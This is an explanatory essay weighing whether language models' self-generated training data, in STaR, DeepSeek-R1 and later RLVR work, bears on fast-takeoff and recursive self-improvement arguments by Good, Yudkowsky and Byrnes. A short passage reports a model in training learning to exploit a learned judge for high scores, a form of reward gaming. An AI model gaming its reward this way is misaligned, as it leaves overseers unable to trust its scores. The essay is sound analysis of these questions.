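# Language models' contributions to their own training as evidence on the detour view

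## What the detour view claims and what would count against it

The detour view is that language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are not on the path to the AI that fast-takeoff arguments describe. A fast takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it within days, weeks or months. People who hold the detour view may think a fast takeoff is quite likely. But they expect it to come from a different kind of algorithm, which nobody has found yet, rather than from systems that learn by imitating human writing, however useful those systems become.

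Since 2022, and much more since 2025, developers have used language models to help build the next ones. Models write worked solutions that their successors train on, find faster versions of the code that training runs on, and write a large share of the laboratories' software. This could be the start of a runaway loop, just good tooling, or something the detour view has always allowed for. To tell which, readers need to know what holders of the view are committed to, and that requires some background on how language models are made.

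### How a language model is made

Developers begin with imitation training, which they usually call pretraining. They collect a very large body of text, most of it by human authors, and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model itself is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Given a run of tokens, it returns a probability for every token that could come next. Training lowers the quantity

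L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token that stands at position t in the text and p is the probability that the model gave it. L is small when the model put high probability on what the author in fact wrote. After each batch of text an automatic procedure nudges the parameters in the direction that shrinks L. Over trillions of tokens the function picks up grammar, facts, styles of argument and a good deal of programming, because all of these help in guessing the next word. Nothing in L rewards the model for being right where the author was wrong.

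After this stage, a model can continue documents but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore fine-tune it by training it further, with the same kind of objective, on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want, such as questions paired with good answers.

The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model produces many attempts at a problem, each attempt is scored, and an update makes high-scoring attempts more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The objective is now to raise the expected score. The score comes from human preferences for some tasks and from a verifier for others. A verifier is any check that doesn't rely on the model's own judgment, such as an answer key, a unit test (a small program that checks another program's output), a proof checker, or a timer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is less tied to human text in one respect,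 because it can strengthen a method that no person ever wrote down if the model finds it and the verifier accepts the result. But an update can only strengthen attempts that the model produces, and at the outset those depend on what it absorbed from human text.

### Good, Yudkowsky and the returns on intelligence

The idea of a takeoff is decades older than language models. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The argument leaves open how fast this would happen. It also depends on a premise Good treated as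 beyond question, that each gain in intelligence leads to a further gain of comparable size.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) is entirely about that premise. Yudkowsky illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. The reactor's behavior depended on k, the average number of neutrons that one neutron produces through fission. With k below 1, the neutron level rose after each adjustment and then settled. When k reached 1.0006, the level doubled every two minutes and would have kept doubling. Yudkowsky chose the reactor as a simple case in which a small change in returns separates a process that levels off from one that does not, and he did not offer it as proof of anything about minds.

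He then sketched what different returns would mean for AI. If k is below 1, each further improvement is so much harder than the last that self-improving machines stall, which he called a fizzle. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the world economy, since no single system contributes more than a small part of the progress. If k is well above 1 and the cycle is short, one system rewrites its software or acquires far more hardware without waiting for a new chip factory, and the result is a "hard takeoff". As evidence for high returns, Yudkowsky pointed to human evolution, where the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it, so better brains apparently did not become exponentially harder to produce. He admitted that this was a heavy simplification. He was also writing before language models of the present kind existed, so nothing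 in the paper commits him to the detour view.

### Three things called recursive self-improvement

The process behind such an explosion is usually called recursive self-improvement, though people now apply the phrase to much weaker things as well. Tom Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traced the vocabulary from Good onwards and found that most terms in this area were used only by the person who invented them. "Recursive self-improvement" is one of the few that caught on, but it has no fixed meaning.

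In a research note for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, Cunningham and a co-author sorted the current uses of the phrase. Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, among others, apply it to any feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models. Nathan Lambert uses it only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Favaro and Clark, at the AI company Anthropic, use it only for fully autonomous growth. The two METR researchers dropped the phrase as a technical term and asked instead whether feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration", which roughly means progress that speeds up through AI's own contribution while human labour, compute and other outside inputs stay fixed.

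Feedback, self-sustaining acceleration and full automation of AI research can each occur without at least one of the others. A laboratory could automate all its research and still see progress level off, because the remaining ideas are hard to find or because there are too few chips to run the experiments. Acceleration could also become self-sustaining while people still did a tenth of the work. Feedback alone is compatible with almost any pace of progress or degree of automation, as an old example from software engineering shows.

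A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions that a processor can run. An optimising compiler also makes the resulting program faster without changing what it computes. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it compiles, so they can run it on its own source code. The first time they do this, they get a faster compiler. Running the faster compiler on the same source takes less time but produces the same program again, because the optimisations in the source have not changed. The compiler's self-improvement therefore ends after one round.

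The feedback can continue if a compiler searches for optimisations until a time limit, because a faster version gets through more of the search. Suppose the first pass brings a gain of 10%, and each gain leads to another that is 30% as large. The gains are then 10%, 3%, 0.9% and so on, and their total approaches 10/(1 − 0.3), or about 14.3%. The feedback never stops, but the total gain stays small. For the total to grow without limit, each gain would have to lead to another at least as large.

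Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, compared the self-optimising compiler to a man who earns $100,000 a year, buys one $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and thinks he has discovered compound interest. The bond raises his earning rate, but his total earnings after t years only go from $100,000t to $100,500t, which is still a straight line. His earnings grow exponentially only if he keeps reinvesting the interest in bonds. If he reinvests a thousandth of his income, the loop is sustained but so weak that any stronger process will overtake it.

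The parable's test is to give the man an unearned $10,000 and see whether his later earning rate rises. Yudkowsky applied the test to chip design, where computers help engineers make better computers. He asked what would happen to Intel's rate of progress if its engineers had to work on ten-year-old machines, or received machines from ten years in the future. He guessed that very little would change, with chips doubling in power every seventeen or nineteen months instead of every eighteen. A commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on hardware from 1998, and Yudkowsky replied that a cluster of old machines could do it at an affordable price. Neither had figures from Intel, so the guess may be wrong, but the test is a good one. With language models, somebody can run it by taking the model away from researchers, or giving them a better one, and timing their work.

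For contrast, Yudkowsky imagined the engineers themselves as software running on the chips they design. If the first doubling of speed takes eighteen months, the next takes nine and the one after that takes four and a half, so the whole series fits within three years unless physical limits intervene. He used this scenario, which he did not think realistic, to illustrate his point that "Intel's engineers running on computers is not like Intel's engineers using computers."

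### Byrnes's case for a different algorithm

Steven Byrnes (2025) gives the clearest full statement of the detour view in *Foom & Doom 1*, an essay on why he still expects a sudden takeoff ("foom" in slang) when most of his colleagues in AI safety do not. Byrnes, who studies the brain's algorithms to help make AI safe, agrees with much of Yudkowsky's old picture but departs from it in thinking that a fast takeoff does not need recursive self-improvement.

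Byrnes starts from the fact that groups of people can write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without anyone outside the group keeping them on course. Language models in mid-2025 were nowhere near able to do this. Byrnes expects that they never will be, whatever further training or surrounding software they receive, because they lack what he calls a "simple(ish) core of intelligence".

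Byrnes points to the human cortex as evidence that such a core exists. He describes it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm, made up of some 100 million repeating units that start in a random state, and credits it with most of human intelligence. For readers who doubt this about the cortex, the whole brain can serve as evidence instead. Its design has to fit into a fairly small genome, and evolution had little time to alter it after the human line split from the chimpanzees'. Yet this one design, unmodified, produced farming, science and rocket ships. A person can learn to steer an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot in a few hours, without a research project first. Byrnes thinks one AI design could likewise work in every domain.

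He thinks imitation is the wrong model for how brains manage this. Children who grow up without a grammatical language invent one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did with the country's sign language. He says a language model whose training text contained no grammatical language would not start producing any. He thinks brains are more like AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero had to work its way up from nothing to the level of a skilled human, and then needed little extra effort to go far beyond it.

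Byrnes therefore guesses that human-level, human-speed AI will need only about one consumer gaming GPU (a graphics chip found in home computers), both to run and to train from scratch. He puts the training compute at a thousandth or less of what developers used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so his estimate is roughly 2 × 10²² or below. He also expects perhaps 0–30 person-years of research between the new kind of system's first impressive result and superintelligence, by which he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence, allows millions of person-years for the same gap.

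The two estimates differ so much because Byrnes thinks the difficult stretch comes at a different point for each kind of system. A language model gains human-level knowledge early through imitation, so it becomes useful quickly and then has trouble getting further. A system that learns as brains do would look useless for years, and any obstacle that could keep it from superintelligence would also keep it from becoming useful. Most of the work would be done before anyone noticed. Byrnes allows between zero and two years of calendar time from apparent irrelevance to superintelligence.

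A formula from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* shows why no self-improvement has to enter:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

A system's rate of improvement is optimisation power, the effort that goes into improving it, divided by recalcitrance, its resistance to improvement. Forecasters who expect language models to take off believe that recalcitrance is high and rising, but that AI systems that do research will make optimisation power rise faster. Byrnes expects recalcitrance to fall sharply once somebody finds the right algorithm. In his view, AI that does excellent AI research would appear during the period of improvement that follows, and would slightly shorten the end of a period that was already short.

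The cortex is good evidence that some compact learning algorithm can reach human-level intelligence and that people have not yet written it down, but it does not show that language models cannot get there by another route. On that point, Byrnes says he is stating a belief and will not argue for it in the essay. Even if the core algorithm is simple, developing it into a capable system may take a long time. One commenter on the essay noted that a thirty-page guide could also convey the core of modern language models, yet developing that core into present systems still took many years of research. He expected early, inefficient versions of any new algorithm to run on very large clusters, probably in combination with imitation, long before anyone made one efficient enough to run on a gaming GPU.

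The same commenter went back to the Go results and estimated that going from skilled human to strongly superhuman play takes 30 to 300 times more compute. Existing data centres could supply even 300 times more in an afternoon if the skilled-human version runs on one home GPU, but it would take years of construction if that version already fills a data centre. The AlphaZero analogy therefore helps Byrnes only if he is also right about compute, where he relies on his own estimates of what the brain computes. In July 2026 he added a note on the long run of efficiency gains in language models, which his critics take as the normal pattern for AI. He thinks the pattern is overstated and attributes the real part of it to language models' dependence on data and compute, which he thinks brain-like AI would not share.

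### Separating the claims

Three claims sit inside the detour view, and evidence can sink one of them while the others stay afloat.

One claim is that imitation gives language models a ceiling near existing human knowledge. Byrnes states his reasoning cautiously, saying that past this ceiling it is "unclear how to make AI much better". But he forecasts without qualification that language models will not reach superintelligence by any means, including reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. He also counts later training stages, tool use and surrounding software as parts of a language model, so if reinforcement learning carries a language model well past what people know, he cannot attribute the result to some other algorithm.

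The strongest evidence against the ceiling claim would be models that train on their own verified output, round after round, and keep improving after they have passed the best human examples. Gains that fade after a few rounds, or that only make a model more reliable at things its training text already covered, would be consistent with the claim. Verifiers can supply information that no human text contains, but they don't exist in every field, so progress confined to mathematics and code would weaken the claim less than progress in fields where answers can't be checked automatically. The word "near" is also ambiguous, because a new proof assembled from familiar techniques goes beyond existing knowledge in one sense and stays close to it in another. People who argue about the ceiling ought to say beforehand which sense they mean.

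The claim that takeoff will come from a different algorithm is much harder to test. Byrnes expects the new approach to remain obscure and unimpressive until shortly before it becomes superintelligent, and he puts its arrival at "probably 5 to 25 years" away. If nobody can point to a promising rival in 2026, that fits his prediction, but it would also be true if no rival were coming. Slow progress in language models would not settle the question either, since they could stall without another approach taking over. The strongest evidence against the claim would be language models running long, open-ended projects such as Byrnes's company with no human help, or advancing AI research at a pace that keeps rising because of their own contribution. The strongest evidence for it would be a system that did not rely on imitation at all and went from solving toy problems to outperforming language models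 on a handful of chips.

The last claim is that language models' help with research is not different in kind from that of earlier tools. Byrnes grants that they will probably help to find the new algorithm, but he puts that help in the same class as PyTorch (a standard software library for machine learning) and Google search. A large uplift, meaning the factor by which AI assistance raises a person's or team's output, does not refute him by itself, since compilers also multiplied what a programmer could produce in a day and everyone still calls them tools. He contrasts tools with an autonomous researcher comparable to a human one, so the most relevant evidence is about who makes the research decisions. A model that writes nine-tenths of a laboratory's code to order may still be a tool in his sense. It would no longer be one if it chose the problems, designed the experiments and judged which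 results deserved a follow-up, all well enough that research carried on at the same speed after the people had left.

This claim could be false even if the one about algorithms is true. If language models, working more or less alone, discovered the brain-like algorithm that Byrnes has in mind, they would be far more than a tool, but takeoff would still come from something other than a language model.

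## Training experiments with reasoning that models wrote themselves

If imitation can't take a language model much beyond existing human knowledge, a model that trains on its own checked reasoning should stop improving close to what its original training text contained. Researchers have run versions of this experiment since 2022, at first with small models and school-level problems. By 2025, the same method with far more computing power had produced some of the best-known reasoning models, and researchers had begun to argue over whether it teaches a model anything new.

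### STaR

Language models answer hard questions more accurately if they write out intermediate steps first. Teaching that habit by imitation takes thousands of worked solutions, which are expensive to commission. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, got a model to write them. They started with GPT-J, a model of 6 billion parameters, a large set of questions with known answers, and a few worked examples. Their procedure, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, runs in rounds:

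1. The model reads the worked examples, then writes a solution and an answer for every question.
2. A program compares each answer with the answer key and discards the solutions that ended wrongly.
3. The model retries each question it failed, this time with the right answer in the prompt. If the new solution arrives at that answer, it joins the training set with the hint removed, as though the model had found it unaided.
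4. The researchers fine-tune the original GPT-J on everything they kept, and the resulting model starts the next round.

They repeated this until accuracy levelled off. To avoid overfitting, they started again from the original GPT-J each round, so progress carried over only through the solutions.

Keeping the correct solutions and imitating them may look like plain fine-tuning, but it is also a simple form of reinforcement learning. Let x be a question, y its correct answer, r the reasoning the model writes and ŷ the answer it gives. The expected number of right answers over the whole dataset is

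J = Σᵢ E[ 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) ],

where 1(·) equals 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't, and E averages over the solutions the model might write. To raise J, one needs its gradient, the direction in which to move the parameters. The gradient of a probability p equals p times the gradient of log p, so

∇J = Σᵢ E[ 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) · ∇ log p(rᵢ, ŷᵢ | xᵢ) ].

The term ∇ log p is the adjustment that makes a given piece of text more probable, and fine-tuning on that text computes the same term. The factor in front of it is zero for every wrong answer, which has the same effect as discarding the solution. Fine-tuning only on correct solutions therefore roughly follows the gradient of a reward that is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The match is approximate because STaR takes the model's most probable solution instead of a random sample and makes several updates on the same batch. The hinted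 solutions also depart from this gradient, because the model has seen the answer when it writes them.

The results varied widely by task. At first, GPT-J added two-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. After one round, it got 32% right. After sixteen rounds, it got 89.5% of sums of up to five digits right, compared with 76.3% for a copy trained on 10,000 sums without reasoning steps. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, accuracy rose from 36.6% to 72.5%, nearly matching the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3, which is about thirty times larger. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, accuracy rose only from 3.1% to 10.7%.

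The loop also required a model with some initial ability. GPT-2, an older and weaker model, could not improve this way even on arithmetic. Without the hints, a model stopped improving once it solved no new problems, because problems it always failed added nothing to the training set.

In the same year, Anthropic introduced a second early method, for behaviour that can't be checked against a correct answer. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues (2022) had a model criticise and rewrite its own replies using a short list of principles written by people, and fine-tuned it on the rewrites. A model then judged which of two replies fitted the principles better, and those judgments served as the reward.

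### DeepSeek-R1

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps STaR's answer check and drops most of its approximations. The best-documented large example is *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The researchers started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model trained only by imitation. They skipped the usual fine-tuning on human solutions because they hypothesized that human reasoning patterns might limit what the model would try.

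For each question the model wrote 16 solutions, and simple rules scored them: does the final answer match the key, does the program pass its tests, does the output follow the required format? If rᵢ is the reward of solution i, the training weight it receives is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (their standard deviation).

Suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are right and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right solution gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Updates then make the right solutions more probable and the wrong ones less probable, whereas STaR didn't train on wrong solutions. If all 16 solutions fail, every reward equals the mean and the question has no effect on training, which was also a limitation of STaR.

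Training ran for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions and a total of 512 solutions. On the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong secondary-school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when it took the most common answer from several solutions. Both of the later scores are well above the average human contestant's. The model's solutions grew much longer as training went on, and it began to stop, reconsider and try other approaches, though it was not directly rewarded for this.

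The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, wrote solutions that were hard to read and switched between English and Chinese, and it was weak at tasks such as writing. To fix this, Guo and colleagues built a second model, DeepSeek-R1, partly from the first one's solutions. They filtered these for correctness and legibility, and people and an older model rewrote them in a more natural style. The team first trained the new model on a few thousand of the rewritten solutions. After a round of reinforcement learning, it produced many solutions per question, and the team kept about 600,000 reasoning samples that passed their checks. They added some 200,000 examples of other kinds, fine-tuned on the combined set, and finished with more reinforcement learning.

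The second model was much more useful than R1-Zero. It scored 92.3 on ArenaHard, a test of how well replies please users, compared with 53.6 for R1-Zero, and its accuracy on recent programming problems was 65.9%, compared with 50.0%. On AIME it scored 79.8%, only slightly more than R1-Zero's 77.9%, and it did slightly worse on a set of graduate-level science questions. Recycling the solutions did not produce a second large gain in mathematics. However, much of the pipeline was meant to make the model readable and agreeable, so it is not a clean test of repeated self-training.

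DeepSeek also fine-tuned several smaller models on R1's output, a process called distillation, and reported that they outperformed the ordinary chat versions of the same models. In this case, a language model's reasoning clearly helped to build other language models. But distillation uses a stronger model's output to improve a weaker one, so it can't by itself improve the strongest model.

### Models that set their own problems

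People still supplied DeepSeek's questions and most of its answer keys. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removed the need for people to supply either. One model both proposes and solves the problems. To propose one, it writes a small program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs the program to get the output. To solve one, it sees two of these three pieces and must supply the third, which may be the output, an input that would produce it, or the program itself. The interpreter checks the answer.

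The solver gets a reward for correct answers. The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's average success rate, or zero if the solver never succeeds, so a task that the solver gets right a quarter of the time gives the proposer 0.75. This pushes the proposer towards tasks at the edge of what the solver can do. Starting from a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on a lot of code, the method raised average accuracy on mathematics tests from 23.9% to 39.1%, although none of the self-made tasks were mathematics problems in the usual sense. "Zero" refers only to the data in this stage, since the starting model had been trained on an enormous amount of human text and code.

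In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model write its own fine-tuning data. Their system, SEAL, reads a passage and writes notes on it, such as a list of implications. A copy of the model is then fine-tuned on those notes and answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The model is rewarded for notes that lead to better answers, so it gradually learns to write more useful ones. Accuracy rose from 32.7% with no training on the passages to 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% achieved with notes from the much larger GPT-4.1. But when the model took in one passage after another, it began to forget the earlier ones, which is a serious problem for a system that is supposed to improve itself indefinitely.

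By 2026 researchers were training models on longer tasks that the models had made themselves. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) does this in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps in which one task may involve several apps. Training uses no human-written tasks or demonstrations, though people built the simulator. A rule checks the state of the apps against a reference state. A rival method, R-Zero, has no such outside reference. It treats the answer that most of the solver's attempts agree on as correct, so it can accept a wrong answer when the model makes the same mistake consistently.

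### New ability or better aim?

A model that goes from 15.6% to 77.9% on a contest has plainly become more useful. But it might have been able to solve those problems all along, on a lucky attempt, and have learned only to do so reliably. To tell the difference, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

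pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Chance per attempt (p) | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 23% |
| 0.02 | 2% | 15% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 99.6% | about 100% |

Training that raises p from 0.02 to 0.5 makes the model 25 times as likely to succeed on a single try but raises pass@256 by less than one percentage point. If training raises p from zero to a positive value, pass@256 also rises. Gains only at small k therefore suggest that the model succeeds more often on problems it could already solve, while gains at large k suggest that it can solve problems it couldn't solve before.

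In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RLVR in this way, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained counterpart at k = 128.

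In hundreds of attempts at a problem with a numerical answer, a model will sometimes reach the right number through bad reasoning. To check whether the base models had done this, the researchers read solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. The researchers found at least one properly reasoned solution from the base model for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K, and for 5 of the 6 they could judge on AIME. The same crossover appeared on programming problems, where guesses hardly ever pass all the tests.

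Yue and colleagues also found that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests it could easily have written them itself. But a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base at every k. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning keeps a model within the range of problems its base can already solve, while training on a stronger model's worked solutions can extend that range.

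Liu and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia replied in *ProRL* that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and covered too few kinds of task. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer on a wider mix of tasks, with measures to keep its output varied, and reported that it succeeded on some tasks where the base model failed on every attempt. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), including several of the ProRL researchers, tested the released models on about 3,400 questions, with at least 1,024 attempts at each. The second ProRL model and its base model both solved 2,388 of them. The ProRL model also solved 48 that the base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model had solved at least once.

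Some of these cases are due to chance, since a model may or may not solve a question with a very low p. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so the imbalance is probably real. Some of the gains are probably real too, because on a few kinds of puzzle the trained model kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, however, ProRL solved 96% at the first attempt and the base model solved 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts.

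Wu and colleagues also point out that a language model gives every possible string of tokens some probability above zero, so in the strict sense the base model can already produce every correct solution, along with every incorrect one. Training can therefore add an ability only in the sense that it takes solutions that were too rare to find and makes them likely enough to appear within a stated number of attempts.

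By that standard, the clearest case of a new ability comes from Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They took an old computer game about sorting coloured tapes, invented a programming language for it that no model could have seen, and generated families of puzzles. In one family, a 4-billion-parameter model failed all 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles. Those 12,800 failures put its average success rate below roughly 1 in 4,000.

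Ordinary pass-or-fail training produced no progress, as the weighting formula predicts. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. After about 100 steps this had stopped helping, and under 1% of programs were fully correct, but that was enough to switch back to the pass-or-fail reward. Almost nothing changed for another 450 steps. Then the model found the key strategy, and its success rate climbed to 100%. The ability was new by any reasonable standard, though producing it required researchers who knew how to grade partly correct programs.

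The models in such experiments did not generalize far from what they had learned. In a related set of tasks about bouncing balls, they handled harder versions and new combinations of familiar elements, but mostly failed when a problem needed a different kind of idea. *OMEGA* (2025) reports the same pattern in mathematics. Training raised accuracy on rotating-polygon problems by nearly 70 percentage points, from 13%, but accuracy on problems that need a new strategy stayed near zero in most settings.

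In June 2026, Chen, Zheng and colleagues replied to Yue's group with an explanation of why pass@256 falls, in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. Suppose a model gets one of its eight training attempts at a problem right. Its estimated success rate is 1/8, which implies a pass@256 of almost 100%. Further training on that problem can barely improve pass@256, but it continues to concentrate the model's output on a few approaches, which hurts performance on other problems. In their runs, the last fifteen of twenty passes through the data raised average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% but cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

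After training, the model could solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but the total fell because it could no longer solve a larger number of others. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. These problems provide no correct attempts to imitate, so the updates make the common wrong approaches less likely, which leaves more probability for rarer approaches.

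A refined version of the method matched or beat the base model's pass@256 on all four benchmarks. Three of the results were nearly ties. On AIME 2025, the score rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems out of 30. A falling pass@256 therefore does not prove that a model learned nothing, but the demonstrated gain in the number of problems the model can solve is small.

Two other papers help explain why the results differ so much. According to *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning straight after imitation training raises both pass@1 and pass@32, but it mainly sharpens if the model has first been fine-tuned on solutions to the same questions. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), reinforcement learning produced new combinations of skills if the model had already learned each skill, and otherwise only made existing answers more likely.

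*Composition-RL* (2026) applied this to ordinary mathematics by chaining problems, so that the answer to one becomes an input to the next. After training on chains of two problems, a 4-billion-parameter model improved from 40% to 69% on chains of three, and a 30-billion-parameter model improved from 58% to 78%.

Chaining also shows that a model can gain new abilities by becoming more reliable at what it can already do. Suppose a proof takes ten steps and a model gets each one right with probability 0.3. The whole proof succeeds with probability 0.3¹⁰, about 6 times in a million. If training raises the probability for each step to 0.9, the proof comes out right 35% of the time. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now complete a proof that it almost never completed before. So even if training only sharpens existing skills, this supports the ceiling claim less than it seems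 to, as long as the model already has the skills that each step needs.

### What the verifier supplies

In all these loops, the model generates candidates and the verifier decides which ones count. Only the verifier can add information the model lacks, and it adds little. R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million solutions during training. If each answer check gives at most one yes-or-no bit, the checks supplied less than a megabyte in total, whereas its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. This does not rule out new abilities, since AlphaZero also learned from little more than who won each game. But it does mean that most of the material the model drew on came from imitation training.

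Guo and colleagues explain their own success in much the same way. They say the base model had been trained on a lot of mathematics, code and reasoning, so it could produce plausible candidates for selection by reinforcement learning. They add that the web pages in its training data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and that it may have gained some ability from these indirectly.

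Part of the gain requires almost no information about which answers are correct. When a checker accepts only answers written in a box, a model is rewarded for using the box, and when Chen and colleagues relaxed that requirement, the base model's scores rose on every benchmark. Studies have found improvement even with noisy or spurious rewards. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined models' internals and concluded that the training changes their final outputs without reshaping how they represent arithmetic errors internally. Any before-and-after comparison that starts from a raw base model probably includes some improvement of this kind.

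A check on the final answer also lets bad reasoning through. Suppose a model works out 30% of a set of five-way multiple-choice questions and guesses the rest. It gets 30% right by reasoning and another 14% by luck, so in about a third of the solutions that pass the check, the reasoning didn't produce the answer. With yes-or-no questions, the share rises above half. Some of the solutions that Zelikman and colleagues trained their model on restated the question and asserted that the answer followed. When they sampled more randomly to get more correct answers, most of the gain came from lucky guesses, and in arithmetic the model's working became nonsensical.

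Some subjects have stricter verifiers, though someone has to build them. A proof checker inspects every step, and a good set of tests is nearly impossible to pass by luck. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training data because their correctness was too hard to determine. For programming problems whose official tests were secret, an older language model did a significant part of the work by writing programs that generate test cases. The team then checked the tests against human programmers' past submissions, dropping any test that known correct programs failed and keeping those that exposed known faulty ones.

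Using a model as the judge removes the need for an answer key, but the model in training can learn to get high scores from the judge without doing the task well. DeepSeek avoided learned judges for mathematics and code for this reason. It used them for general helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because it found that longer training led the model to exploit the judge. *CPMobius* (2026) notes similar problems with methods that reward a model for its own confidence or consistency, some of which end in repetitive output or collapse.

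### When training on model output makes a model worse

In work on imitation training, "collapse" refers more specifically to models' text getting worse when each model is trained on the previous one's output. As the web fills up with machine-written text, later models will imitate earlier ones. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a new dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process for several generations. The text got worse each time, and by the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

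The cause is largely statistical. A phrase that makes up one in a thousand of some class of expressions has about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of not appearing in a sample of a thousand. A model that learns only from a sample without the phrase may never produce it, and then no later generation can recover it. Rare expressions therefore tend to disappear first, and what remains becomes more and more uniform. Pass@256 falls under reinforcement learning for a similar reason, since training on a few samples favours whatever is already common.

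This result depends on each generation's data replacing the last. When Shumailov's group kept a tenth of the original data in every round, the damage was much milder. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that people do not delete the old web when new text arrives, and asked what happens if data accumulates. Their simplest case is fitting a line to noisy points. With replacement, every generation adds a fresh error of variance v, so after n generations the variance is nv and grows without limit. With accumulation, the nth batch is only one nth of the data, so its error shrinks by a factor of n and its variance by n². The total is

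v(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …),

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times v. Their experiments with language models fitted this picture.

However, a model that avoids collapse does not necessarily improve. In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues showed for a class of simple models that when even 1% of the training data is flawed synthetic data, adding more of the same mixture can stop reducing the error. Several of the same researchers found in *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) that selecting the synthetic examples with a verifier, even an imperfect one, can restore the benefit of adding data. This fits the experience with reasoning data. A model's unfiltered output passes on its errors along with its knowledge, but the output can improve the model's successor if a filter that draws on information from outside the model first removes some of the errors.

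### Where this leaves the imitation ceiling

The ceiling claim, stated without qualification, is wrong in fields where answers can be checked. Reinforcement learning can take a language model from no success in thousands of attempts to near-perfect success on a type of problem that its training text did not cover, but this does not happen by default. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that a single pass-or-fail reward does not distinguish between keeping rare solutions, reinforcing common ones and discovering new ones, and that expanding the range of problems a model can solve requires something extra, such as search, tools, a sequence of easier problems or a better teacher.

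None of these experiments shows a model improving round after round beyond the best human examples, which would be stronger evidence. STaR levelled off, and DeepSeek's second model gained little in mathematics over its first. In the longest of the small-model runs, the problems the model could no longer solve outnumbered those it had newly become able to solve. Most of the pass@k comparisons used models of 32 billion parameters or fewer, so they are weak evidence of how far a much larger effort would get.

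These experiments also could not have shown that models can go beyond human knowledge, because nearly all of them used problems with an answer key, which somebody has usually solved already. Showing that requires a verifier that can check results nobody has produced before. A proof checker can do this for a new theorem and a timer can do it for a faster program, so evolutionary searches over programs are a better test.

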